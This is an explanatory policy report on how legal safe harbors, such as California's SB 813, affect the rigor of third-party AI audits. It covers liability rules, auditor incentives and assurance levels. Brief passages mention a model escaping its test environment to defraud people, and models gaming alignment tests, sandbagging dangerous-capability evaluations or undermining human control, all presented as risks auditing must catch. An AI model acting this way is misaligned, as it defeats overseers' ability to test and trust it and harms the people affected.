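# How legal safe harbors for certified systems shape the rigor of AI audits

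## What a safe harbor for certified AI systems is

A safe harbor is a legal rule that protects a party from some liability or enforcement if it meets a stated condition. For AI developers, the condition now under discussion is holding a certificate, a formal statement by an outside body that a system or its developer meets a stated standard. A certificate makes a company harder to sue over certain harms, or impossible to sue over them under the strongest versions of the rule. Companies without a certificate remain subject to ordinary law.

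Legislators took up the idea in 2025. California's original bill offered civil immunity for harms from AI that a state-designated private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reported that an amended version became law in September 2026 and creates a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that government approves to verify AI systems.

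Any such certificate is only as good as the audit behind it. In an AI audit, someone other than the developer examines an AI system or its developer against stated criteria. The audit's rigor is the chance that the auditor finds and reports a serious defect if one exists. Legal protection could raise or lower that chance.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses "safe harbor" for a separate proposal, which asks AI companies not to sue or suspend outside researchers who test their systems in good faith. A certificate instead protects the company whose system is tested.

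### The parties and the law between them

A safe harbor involves five parties. The developer builds the system and wants the protection. The auditor examines the system and signs the certificate or refuses to. A government body decides which auditors' certificates count. In California, that body is the Government Operations Agency, which must certify IVOs by January 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). A court, or in some versions a regulator, later gives the certificate its legal effect. The fifth party is the injured person, who had no say in the earlier dealings and may first hear of the auditor when the developer's lawyers produce the certificate.

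An auditor certifies a developer or product, and the government accredits the auditor (statutes also call this licensing or designation). Accreditation means the auditor has satisfied the government that it is competent and independent, but it does not establish how thoroughly the auditor examined a particular model.

The protection matters because of tort law. A tort is a wrongful act that harms a person or their property and entitles the victim to sue for compensation. In the United States, tort law is mostly state law, and judges have built much of it case by case. The most relevant tort here is negligence, for which the injured person must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to meet it, and caused the harm through that failure. Courts judge whether the developer met its duty by the standard of care, which is roughly what a reasonably careful company would have done in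 the same position. Dean Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that for the most capable AI systems, judges and juries would have to work out that standard after the harm, one lawsuit at a time. Ball is a policy analyst who later advised the White House on AI, and his paper contains the most detailed plan for a safe harbor of this kind.

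### One certificate, from application to lawsuit

Under Ball's plan, a legislature first authorizes a commission, which licenses several private bodies that have shown technical skill and independence from industry. Each body publishes its own standards for safety and security. A developer that sells, for example, an AI agent that can write and send email may choose one of these bodies and apply for certification, but it isn't required to. The body audits the company against its standards, issues a certificate if the company meets them, and checks each year whether it still does.

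Some months later, a fraudster uses the agent to empty the savings accounts of several hundred retired people, and one of them sues the developer. Without a certificate, the case would depend on whether the developer was negligent, including whether it could have foreseen this use and whether a careful company would have blocked it. With the certificate, the claim fails because the safe harbor protects the developer from all tort liability for harm arising from other people's misuse of the model. The victim can still sue the fraudster but may not be able to find him.

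A developer loses the protection if it acted recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence. The safe harbor also doesn't block claims under statutes, such as consumer protection and civil rights law, or claims over the developer's own use of its models. For example, if a model escaped from a company's test environment and began defrauding strangers, the company would face ordinary liability.

The auditor can revoke a developer's certificate if the developer stops complying. The commission reviews each auditor periodically and can withdraw its license for negligence, such as ignoring a client's violations. Every developer certified by that auditor then immediately loses its protection, even if it did nothing wrong. Ball calls this a blunt instrument and intends it to be one. A careful company would have a reason to avoid an auditor known for leniency, since it could lose its own protection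 after another client's disaster.

Ball also describes weaker versions. The full shield could apply only up to some level of damage, such as $500 million. Above that, developers would get a rebuttable presumption, meaning that the court assumes they took reasonable care until the other side brings evidence against it. The presumption could also replace the shield altogether. The retired plaintiff would then get a hearing, but she would have to bring evidence to overcome the presumption. Ball expects that some developers would not bother to join on those terms, so leaving more for a court to examine weakens the reason to seek a certificate.

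### Where the idea came from

The idea of private AI auditors predates the idea of legal protection for the systems they certify. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar now at Johns Hopkins University, proposed licensed private regulators for the wider economy in a 2017 book. She and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the model to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). In that paper, the one difference between the model and self-regulation is that government, not the regulated company, decides what outcomes regulation must achieve.

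*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set required outcomes and license private regulators that can show they achieve them. These regulators would develop their own methods and compete for clients. The proposal responds to two problems. Governments lack the technical ability to turn broad legal demands into workable tests for AI, which the paper calls a technical deficit. Industry has that ability, but when it writes the standards itself, unelected people settle questions of value that belong to the public, which the paper calls a democratic deficit.

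One of their examples concerns biological weapons. A government announces a date by which every developer of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose systems) must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their flaws. An expert group grants licenses based on whether a company's tests warrant high confidence that a model will not help non-state actors produce certain listed toxins. The group revises its standard for "high confidence" as the methods improve.

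Hadfield and Clark propose that governments require developers to buy regulation. Ball, who names their paper among his largest sources of inspiration, makes participation voluntary instead. In his version, the state offers developers the legal protection of a safe harbor in exchange for taking part.

Fathom, a philanthropically funded nonprofit that refuses donations from AI companies, turned this version into model legislation, according to AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Ball held a fellowship at Fathom when he wrote his paper. Fathom now describes a weaker reward than his, in which a product that passes gains a rebuttable presumption of compliance or supporting evidence for use in litigation. It has also narrowed what would be voluntary. Its June 2026 essay *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* calls for mandatory verification for catastrophic risks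 such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. For harms to person and property, it keeps the voluntary bargain of verification in return for legal protection. Illinois's July 2026 law requires large frontier developers to undergo an audit every year rather than relying on such a bargain.

### Why proponents want it

Their first argument is about speed. Legislatures are slow by design, and Fathom's *Independent Oversight Marketplace for AI* argues that rules fixed in statute are too static for a technology that keeps changing. Ball gives the example of several laws and bills that used technical thresholds to define which models they covered. Developers then found that further training by trial and reward could produce much stronger "reasoning" models, and many of the thresholds would have missed these models even though they were plainly at the frontier. A private auditor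 could have rewritten its criteria without waiting for a legislature. Ball adds, as a smaller benefit, that an auditor working with several developers can pass safety information among them, where direct exchange between rivals might break antitrust law.

Proponents use a second argument to justify protecting the auditor's client in court, which is that a voluntary scheme needs to offer an incentive to join and that tort liability is poorly suited to AI anyway. Ball observes that people who lose money to a telephone swindle cannot sue the telephone company, and he thinks AI will become a foundation for other activity in much the same way. He also complains that juries award very different sums for similar harms, and that only about half of the money paid out in tort cases reaches victims, compared with an estimated 85 percent under the federal program that compensates people injured by vaccines.

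The comparison with the vaccine program supports a safe harbor less than it seems to, because that program replaces the lawsuit with a payment. Ball's plan includes no such fund, so a victim whose claim fails because of a certificate gets nothing from the developer. The plan is therefore justified only if it prevents harm, which requires good audits.

In *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet*, published in The Dispatch in 2025, the policy researcher Anton Leicht noted that a safe harbor attracts developers only while liability is unpredictable enough to frighten even careful ones. If courts or legislators made the law of AI negligence clear and tolerable, a responsible company would have much less reason to submit to an audit. Supporters of certification would therefore have some interest in leaving the law unclear.

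### Two predictions

Proponents expect legal protection to persuade developers who would otherwise keep outsiders away to apply for certificates, which requires opening their systems and records to auditors. With more clients and better access, the auditors would learn what works and improve their standards. Andrew Freedman, a co-founder of Fathom, told Axios' *Bill spotlight* that risk would remain, but less of it than under the industry's ordinary standard. If proponents are right, audits of these developers should uncover defects that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

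Skeptics expect developers to want the certificate and care little about the audit. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that poorly designed third-party assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". On this view, developers hire whichever approved auditor demands the least, and strict auditors either lose clients or lower their standards.

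The disagreement is about two kinds of value a certificate can have. Its legal value is what the legal protection it brings is worth to its holder, regardless of what the certificate reveals about quality. Its information value is what it is worth because customers, insurers or courts learn something true from it. A certificate from any approved auditor has legal value, but it has little information value unless the auditor is rigorous.

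As a hypothetical example, suppose the safe harbor is worth $50 million to a developer. A strict audit costs $5 million, including the repairs it requires, and its reputation brings in $2 million of extra sales. A lenient audit costs $1 million and brings in no extra sales.

| | Strict auditor | Lenient auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Without a safe harbor | loses $3 million | loses $1 million |
| With a safe harbor | gains $47 million | gains $49 million |

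Without legal protection, this developer buys no audit. With it, the developer buys the lenient one. Proponents would be right that protection brings developers into the scheme, and skeptics would be right that those developers choose lenient audits. Only a larger information value would change the choice. If a strict auditor's name brought in $6 million of sales instead of $2 million, the developer would prefer the strict audit even with the safe harbor.

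Ball's rule on revoked licenses is meant to change the developer's choice of auditor in another way. If the lenient auditor has more than a 4 percent chance of losing its license, and the developer's $50 million in protection with it, while the strict auditor has no such risk, the strict auditor becomes the better buy. The larger the protection, the smaller this risk needs to be, so a generous safe harbor could in principle produce stricter audits than a modest one. But the developer has to believe that the government will notice a lax auditor and revoke its license, even when doing so strips protection from many companies at once.

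Hadfield and Clark find the same problem in their compulsory model. They argue that private regulators should not compete on quality, because each must prove its results to keep its license. But they concede that regulators that want business may help clients cheat unless the government measures those results and can credibly suspend or revoke their licenses. They cite the credit rating agencies before 2008 and the certification of Boeing's 737 MAX as cases where public oversight of such intermediaries failed. California does not have to certify its first IVOs until 2028, so for now the evidence on how auditors behave when the law rewards their clients has to come from older industries like these.

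## What the certificate does in court and before regulators

The legal value of a certificate depends on what a judge or regulator must do when a developer presents it. Under the weakest rule, a jury hears about the certificate and decides how much weight to give it. The strongest rule leaves the injured person with no case. In eighteen months, California's legislature moved from close to the strongest rule to the weakest.

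### The degrees of protection

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that buys a certified AI application for its fleet of self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems, and sends the cars out anyway. One of them kills a pedestrian. To compare the rules, suppose also that the developer's own tests had shown the application missing pedestrians at dusk, that the auditor never asked for those tests, and that a court would put the family's loss at $8 million.

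Without a safe harbor, the family could sue the developer for negligence. It would have to persuade a jury that, more likely than not, the developer was careless and the carelessness caused the death. The family might also claim that the application was a defective product, although American courts have not settled when software counts as a product. The developer's care would matter much less to that claim.

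The weakest protection makes the certificate admissible evidence, so the jury may hear about it. The family still has to prove everything it did before. The developer's lawyers show the jury the certificate, the family's lawyers reply that the auditor never saw the dusk tests, and the jurors decide what the certificate shows about the developer's care. A developer may not need a new statute for this. The Consumer Attorneys of California, a trial lawyers' group, told the committee that courts can already consider whether a company followed industry standards when judging whether it acted reasonably.

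The effect of a rebuttable presumption depends on which of two burdens it shifts. A side with the burden of producing evidence must offer some evidence on a point or lose before the jury considers it. A side with the burden of persuasion loses if the jury has heard everything and still cannot decide. Lawyers often call both the burden of proof.

In a negligence case, the injured person already has to produce evidence of carelessness and persuade the court of it, so a presumption that the developer was careful adds little to what the family must do. If the presumption concerns only the production of evidence, it drops away once the family produces the dusk tests, and the case continues much as if the developer had no certificate. The presumption matters more when a family has no evidence from inside the company. Courts sometimes let a jury infer carelessness from the accident itself, when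 accidents of that type rarely happen without it. A certified developer could argue that this inference is not enough to overcome the presumption. A legislature could also strengthen the presumption by requiring "clear and convincing" evidence of carelessness, a higher standard than "more likely than not".

A cap on damages limits the payment without changing the trial. The family still has to prove negligence, but if the jury finds a loss of $8 million and the cap is $2 million, the family collects a quarter of its loss. Ball's variant instead protects the developer most against smaller claims, with a full shield up to $500 million and a presumption above that. The family of one pedestrian would get nothing from the developer, while the victims of a billion-dollar disaster could still go to court. A cap is therefore most valuable to a developer that fears a catastrophe, and Ball's threshold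 to one that expects many ordinary accidents.

With an affirmative defense, the developer defeats the claim by proving a further fact, and the strength of the defense depends on what that fact is. If the developer has to prove only that the application held a certificate on the day of the accident, a copy of the certificate is enough and the dusk tests become irrelevant. If the developer also had to prove that it had shown the auditor every relevant test result, the family could defeat the defense by pointing to tests the auditor never saw. That requirement would make the audit itself an issue in the case and give the developer a reason to want a thorough one.

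Immunity means that nobody can hold the developer liable for the harms the rule covers. It can differ from an affirmative defense mainly in timing. A judge may be able to dismiss a claim against an immune developer before discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over its documents, so the family might never learn that the dusk tests existed. Ball's plan makes an exception for reckless developers, so the family could try to prove that this one knew of the danger and ignored it. But they would need the dusk tests to prove that, and the judge might dismiss the case before they could demand them.

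### How California's bill changed

SB 813 began in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep patient records, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). A month later its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for certifying AI systems. The bill's approach to liability then changed three times.

| Version | Who approves the auditors | What certification or an audit does in court |
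|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney General | Affirmative defense for any defendant, except against claims of intentional misconduct |
| May 1, 2025 | Attorney General | Rebuttable presumption of care, for developers only |
| January 5, 2026 | A new state commission | No stated effect |
| June 16, 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | No stated effect |
| July 2, 2026 | A state agency, using a commission's criteria | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |
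| September 9, 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant but not conclusive |

The March 2025 version was formally an affirmative defense, but it came close to immunity. A defendant had to prove only that the model or application held a certificate at the time of the injury. The defense covered every claim for personal injury or property damage, whatever its legal basis, unless the claim alleged intentional misconduct. A defendant could be negligent or even reckless and still use the defense, whereas a reckless developer would have lost its protection under Ball's plan.

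The California Senate Judiciary Committee objected that the defense would protect too many defendants. In the self-driving example, it protected the fleet company as well as the developer, even though the fleet company had seen the danger for itself. The committee argued that such companies would have a reason not to investigate certified products, because a company that never investigated could hardly have intended the harm. In another example, a certified chatbot encourages a user to commit suicide, and the defense would have prevented the family from using a right to sue that a separate bill was about to create.

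Consumer and children's groups objected that the defense depended on the certificate's status on the day of the injury. In their example, an armed AI drone accidentally brings down an airliner, and the developer keeps its protection even if the Attorney General had already taken action against the certifying body and that body had begun to withdraw the certificate. Ball's plan avoids part of this problem because every client loses its protection as soon as its auditor loses its license.

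Three groups representing companies that stood to gain from the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed the March version. The California Chamber complained that terms such as "heightened care" had no objective meaning, and it and TechNet both objected to excluding industry from the certifying bodies. Their opposition is some reason to doubt that developers value legal protection as highly as the bargain assumes. But a trade group might also oppose a voluntary scheme because it expects a compulsory one to follow.

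McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care. Only developers could use it, so the fleet company would have faced an ordinary negligence claim. Certificates would also cover particular models and applications, not whole companies. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption through "the introduction of admissible evidence the court finds is contrary to the presumption". This appears to require only that the plaintiff produce contrary evidence, in which case the dusk tests would have been enough for the pedestrian's family. Because the presumption concerned care, it gave the developer little protection against a claim that its product was defective. The change therefore removed most of the protection the March version had offered, at least against plaintiffs with ordinary evidence of carelessness.

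The committee approved the amended bill by ten votes to none on April 29, 2025, but the Senate's Appropriations Committee held it back on May 23, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). When the bill returned in January 2026, it no longer included the presumption. In the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the summary of provisions lists a new state commission and a duty on IVOs to certify and decertify systems, but no effect of certification in court. The same document still carries a cost estimate written for the earlier version. Safe harbors are meant to reduce litigation, but the estimate warned that the presumption might bring additional lawsuits and could make trials more complex.

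TechNet had a new complaint, that the bill "lacks clear incentives". Fathom, the bill's sponsor, counted the alignment of business incentives among its strengths. But the January version no longer offered developers any advantage in court for submitting to outside certification. The Senate still passed it by 31 votes to 7.

In June, McNerney rewrote the bill again, replacing certification with two tiers of standards that a commission would publish for auditors to apply. The minimum tier covered compliance with state law, and the advanced tier was for systems that substantially exceeded it. Two weeks later, amendments described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) added the rule that survives today. It makes the fact of an audit relevant evidence in a lawsuit over harm from AI.

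By then, the Consumer Attorneys of California and the consumer and children's groups that had attacked the liability shield were no longer registered as opponents, while TechNet and the California Chamber still were. Other parts of the bill had also changed, so the loss of the shield may not fully explain this. Still, the groups that speak for injured people had objected mainly to the shield, and most of the remaining objections came from business.

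In August the legislature dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency. The Assembly passed the final version on August 30 by 67 votes to 6, and the Senate agreed the same day with no votes against. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, 2026.

### What the enacted law gives a developer

The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, contains no immunity, affirmative defense, cap or presumption, and it creates no certificate. The agency designates IVOs for their expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, but the act does not empower them to certify anything or require any developer to hire one.

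One sentence of the original bargain remains. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified in accordance with the act is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The pedestrian's family would have to prove the same things as they would without an audit, and the fleet company would have no special protection.

The sentence leaves much for judges to decide. It covers whether an audit took place but not what the audit found, so the family could use an audit that found problems just as the developer could use a clean one. It does not require the auditor to be an IVO. It is also unclear which standards count. The July draft referred to standards that the state would publish, but the final act has the agency "identify and consider" existing standards while it writes criteria for choosing IVOs. A court may have to decide whether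 a standard considered for that purpose also counts in a lawsuit.

The final text also changed what the audit must cover. The July draft required an audit "on the system or model", but the enacted sentence omits those words. Elsewhere, the act defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a developer needs in order to comply with state law. In the pedestrian case, the developer might therefore offer an audit of its compliance procedures, even if nobody had tested how well the application detects people at dusk. A judge could still let the jury hear about that audit, and the family's lawyers would have to explain why it proved so little.

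A further provision prevents a court from holding a developer liable "solely" because it failed to comply with a standard. The protection is modest, since the family could still use that failure as part of its case. Developers don't need an audit to benefit from it.

An audit therefore has little legal value in California. In the earlier example, a safe harbor worth $50 million led a developer to buy the lenient audit. With an evidence rule worth almost nothing, that developer would lose money on either audit, as it would with no legal protection, and would have no reason to buy one. Legal protection this weak is unlikely to corrupt audits, but it is also unlikely to persuade developers to buy them.

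Demand would have to come from customers, insurers or other laws. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, expects more audit requirements to follow and calls 2027 "the year of the AI audit" (MLex, 2026). The companion act, AB 1405, prepares for that demand by regulating auditors. It requires a public registry by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell covered audits, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 sets a January 2028 deadline for writing the criteria and procedures for IVOs, but no deadline for the agency to designate one.

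### Connecticut's narrower rule

Connecticut also chose an evidence rule, but with tighter limits. Section 33 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), known as Public Act 26-15, set up a pilot program for independent verification. A developer could never use the verification against the state. It was admissible only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for harms within the scope that the state had approved.

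California's sentence has none of these limits, because it applies to any action alleging that an AI system caused harm. If a state attorney general sued over the pedestrian's death, a developer could cite its audit in California but not in Connecticut. The limit on scope matters in private cases too, because a developer whose system had been verified only for cybersecurity would gain nothing from the audit in a suit over a road accident.

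The legislature replaced section 33 in the same session through another bill, HB 5222. That bill substituted "substantially similar provisions" and let the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five verification bodies, according to the Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026). It became Public Act 26-100 (UConn, *2026 Legislative Session Summary*, 2026). The research office's description suggests that the evidence rule survived in some form, but the exact wording now depends on section 47 of the new act.

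Connecticut may produce the first direct evidence on whether such a small reward attracts developers. Under the original section, a policy institute at the University of Connecticut had to report on the pilot's performance by the end of January 2029. Its criteria could include the level of industry participation and whether the program met its targets for preventing harm. Low participation would support Ball's worry that developers will not join for a weak reward, while high participation would suggest that they find other value in verification, such as customers' trust.

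Other states are at earlier stages. Fathom reports that Virginia has ordered its technology commission to study IVOs. Ohio has a proposal, HB 628, which TechNet cited in California as part of a growing patchwork of state rules.

### Protection from regulators

A company may also want protection from regulators, and the European Union's AI Act provides one form of it, the presumption of conformity. European standards bodies write technical standards at the European Commission's request, and the Commission cites the accepted ones in the EU's Official Journal. If a company builds a high-risk AI system to a cited standard, regulators must presume the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers. They can still show that it does not, and the presumption does not apply to requirements outside the standard.

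The presumption of conformity in the EU's AI Act differs from a safe harbor for certified systems in two respects. First, it comes from following a harmonized standard, so a company can have it without a certificate. For most of the stand-alone high-risk uses the act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, developers may carry out the required assessment themselves. Second, the presumption concerns a company's duties under the act and does not decide whether the company must compensate someone its system has injured.

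Injury claims fall under separate rules, including the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. The court presumes that the product was defective if the developer broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that type of harm. It takes compliance with every rule into account, but does not presume from it that the product was free of defects. A separate defense applies only if the legal requirements caused the defect.

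The pedestrian's family would therefore be better placed in Europe than under any version of SB 813. Proving that the developer had broken a relevant safety rule would help the family's claim, and the developer could not defeat that claim just by showing full compliance. European law thus gives companies a reason to meet standards without letting a certificate block victims' claims.

Some American laws and bills offer protection in return for steps other than an audit. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect in January 2026, gives a company a defense if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially follows the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defense applies against the regulator but not in an ordinary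 tort suit by an injured person. The RISE Act, a federal bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their systems. Its main condition is that developers publish information about how their models work and where they fail.

These conditions are cheaper to meet than an audit, and they depend heavily on what the developer says about itself. If a legislature offered similar protection for disclosure and certification, a developer interested only in the protection would choose disclosure. A safe harbor meant to bring in outside auditors therefore has to offer more for certification than for disclosure.

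### Audits that earn no protection

Illinois's SB 315 simply requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited every year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describes any material departure from it and assesses the developer's internal controls. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may see the report, and the developer must publish a summary.

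The most direct legal effect of such an audit is to expose the developer to enforcement. The attorney general can start an investigation from a report that lists departures from the law, while a clean report gives the developer no special protection. Making audits mandatory ensures that developers take part, but not that the audits are rigorous. A developer that fears enforcement still has a reason to look for a lenient auditor, just as one that hopes for immunity does.

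The same committee describes the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 federal draft from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. It would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it unredacted records. A federal center would receive the results and could refer cases to the Attorney General. The draft keeps the licensed private auditor from the safe harbor model but replaces the legal reward with enforcement. Trahan and another representative introduced a bipartisan bill in July, according to MLex, but Congress had passed no such law by early December.

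A law could also make the audit a condition of release. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in June 2026 that governments should regulate frontier models somewhat like aircraft. Qualified third parties would test the models, and the authorities could block or reverse the release of one that failed. Permission to release a model could be worth far more to a developer than an evidence rule, and more than immunity from a few lawsuits. The pressure on the auditor would therefore grow, even though the law contained no safe harbor.

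### Whether weak protection stays weak

California's rule relies on judges and juries to weigh an audit instead of simply accepting it. American courts have faced a similar task in employment law, where employers accused of discrimination often point to their grievance procedures, written policies and formal evaluation systems. These may show that an employer takes the law seriously, or they may exist mainly for display.

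In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), the sociologist of law Lauren Edelman and her colleagues examined how judges responded to these structures in a sample of federal employment discrimination opinions from the 1960s to the 1990s. For each opinion, they recorded whether the judge mentioned such a structure, treated it as relevant, and deferred to it. Deference meant taking the structure's presence as a sign of compliance without examining whether it worked.

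Judges deferred more often over the period. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiff had little clout, and when the legal theory required them to rule on something they could not observe directly, such as an employer's motives. The pattern suggests that formal structures can gain legal weight through repeated use, without a legislature granting it.

In 1998 the Supreme Court turned part of this practice into a rule. In *Faragher* and *Ellerth*, it gave employers an affirmative defense against certain claims of harassment by supervisors. The employer must prove that it took reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment, and that the employee unreasonably failed to use the available procedures. An anti-harassment policy with a complaint procedure had been just one piece of evidence, but it now became a central part of a formal defense that gave employers much stronger protection.

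AI cases share some of the features associated with judicial deference. A judge cannot observe how carefully a developer trained and tested a model, and an audit report is a ready substitute. Many plaintiffs will know far less about the system than the company they are suing. The words "not conclusive" bar a California court from treating an audit as settling the case, but the court could still give a poor audit great weight.

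The comparison has limits. Employers created their own structures, whereas an AI audit comes from outside the company, so a judge may have better grounds for relying on it. Edelman and her colleagues studied what judges wrote, so their data cannot show how many of the employers had discriminated, and some of the deference may have been justified. Juries decide many of the injury cases that go to trial without giving reasons, and they may respond to an audit differently from judges.

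The employment cases therefore show how an evidence rule can grow, though this one may not. A legislature could reduce the risk by requiring any developer that relies on an audit to give the court the full report, including what the auditor did not test. The pedestrian's family could then show that the audit had not covered the application's performance at dusk. California's act has no such requirement, so the family would have to obtain the report through discovery.

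## What an AI audit checks and how its rigor can be measured

An honest, careful auditor can still leave unanswered the question that matters to an injured person. In the self-driving example, the family wants to know how well the application detects people at dusk, but the developer may have hired the auditor to find out something else.

### Three things an auditor might examine

If the developer had publicly promised to test the application in poor light before every release, an auditor hired to check its promises would look for records of those tests, find them, and report that the company had kept its word, even though the application had done badly in the tests. An auditor hired to check its processes might use a standard that calls for a written procedure for reviewing failed tests and a manager responsible for it. The company could have both even if the manager had approved the release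 despite the bad results. Only an auditor hired to examine the system itself would have to report how often it misses pedestrians.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which is checking whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which is measuring or analyzing the properties of a system or the organization that runs it. The paper recommends that auditors of frontier developers do both and cover the whole company, because an auditor who studies one component may wrongly assume that the rest is equally sound.

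Many certificates cover much less. Companies already sell certification under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald, 2026) points out that the standard covers how an organization manages AI and is not a technical specification for individual systems. New York City's Local Law 144 does require employers that use automated hiring tools to have an auditor test the tool itself, but the auditor only has to compare how it treats applicants of different sexes and races, not check whether it picks capable workers.

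An audit of legal compliance can check only what the law requires. Brundage and colleagues compared two state laws on frontier AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, with their own list of risks. The laws fully cover information security, such as the theft of a model. They partly cover deliberate misuse and unintended behavior by the system, and they leave out harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence and encouragement of self-harm. An auditor who checked compliance with only these two laws could therefore pass a developer without reading any of its chatbot's conversations, even if the chatbot encouraged suicide.

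### From criteria to report

Autischer and his colleagues show the steps of an assessment on a small scale. Their system reads emotions in the faces of people watching an interactive film, whose story changes in response. They rebuilt the system, assessed it, improved it and assessed it again. This was self-certification rather than an audit, since the same people built and judged the system, but an outside auditor would follow much the same steps.

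The researchers first took their criteria from a catalogue by Fraunhofer, a German research organization. It works as a long questionnaire about six qualities: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They then considered how much harm a failure of each quality could do in an art installation. They rated several as medium risks but had time to examine only reliability and fairness.

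The next step is getting access. Autischer and his colleagues already had the code and the data, but an outside auditor has to negotiate for them. An auditor that can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs may find a defect, but it has weak grounds for reporting that there is none. With internal documents, it would also see the dusk tests that the developer had already run. Staff could explain why nobody acted on those tests, which the documents may not record. Access to the model's internals lets the auditor study how the model produces its answers. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators of frontier AI had only an ordinary user's access as of December 2025, and very few could examine a model's internals.

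Auditors next test the system. When Autischer and colleagues tried to assess fairness, the original data contained too little information about race and age to show whether the system worked equally well for everyone, so they switched to data that contained enough. Technical tests then exposed further problems, including inconsistent performance, that an assessor who only read the documentation could have missed. The choice of tests matters as much as the effort put into them, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own measures instead of confirming results on tests that the company selected.

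The auditor then has to judge which defects are serious and how strong a conclusion the evidence supports. Autischer and his colleagues concluded that the improved system met the catalogue's criteria for reliability and fairness, but they did not conclude that it complied with the EU's AI Act. A certificate marked only "passed" would have hidden this limit and the fact that they had not assessed four other qualities.

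Finally, the auditor writes the report, and the developer usually sees a draft. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. They also accept that the public may get only a summary or a redacted version, as long as the developer's board and, in some cases, regulators receive the full text. This stage matters for rigor because an auditor can find a defect and then omit or understate it in the report.

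### Why a passed test may not predict behavior in use

Some failures are too rare for a test to catch reliably. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations. An auditor who runs 1,000 test conversations has about a one in ten chance of seeing it. If the chatbot has a million conversations a day with the public, it will give dangerous advice about a hundred times a day.

The test may also measure the wrong thing. A model's score is inflated if its training data included the test questions, and even a high benchmark score may have little to do with the work customers give the model. Developers also keep changing their systems after a test. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate finding may become misleading within days or weeks, which raises the question of when a certificate should expire.

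Unlike ordinary products, an AI model may have learned to adapt to its inspectors. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Developers publish scores on tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its makers intend, but outsiders can hardly tell whether training made the model better behaved or just taught it to do well on those tests. A model might also deliberately perform badly on a test of dangerous abilities.

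Cotra, who works at the evaluation nonprofit METR but was writing for herself, thinks people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" as if the science were further along than it is. Developers rarely make structured, standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. If she is right, even a rigorous auditor could not honestly certify that a frontier model will remain under control. The auditor could still certify narrower facts, such as whether the developer ran the tests it had promised.

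### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels differ mainly in how much the auditor takes on trust. They do not measure a system's safety, so a dangerous system could receive a very thorough audit.

At level 1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. In the pedestrian case, the auditor could report that the results it received support the developer's claims, but it could not rule out that the developer had withheld the dusk tests. The paper recommends this level as a baseline for frontier AI.

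A level 2 auditor sees more of the company's private information, relies less on what the company says and looks at risks across the company. The auditor might search the test records directly and ask how the company decides on releases. It could then draw conclusions about the developer as well as the application, although a determined developer may still be able to deceive it. Brundage and colleagues want the companies closest to the frontier to reach this level soon.

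Auditors at level 3 would check still more for themselves, and at level 4 they could rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions. Neither level is feasible yet, because auditors would need new technical methods and much deeper cooperation from companies.

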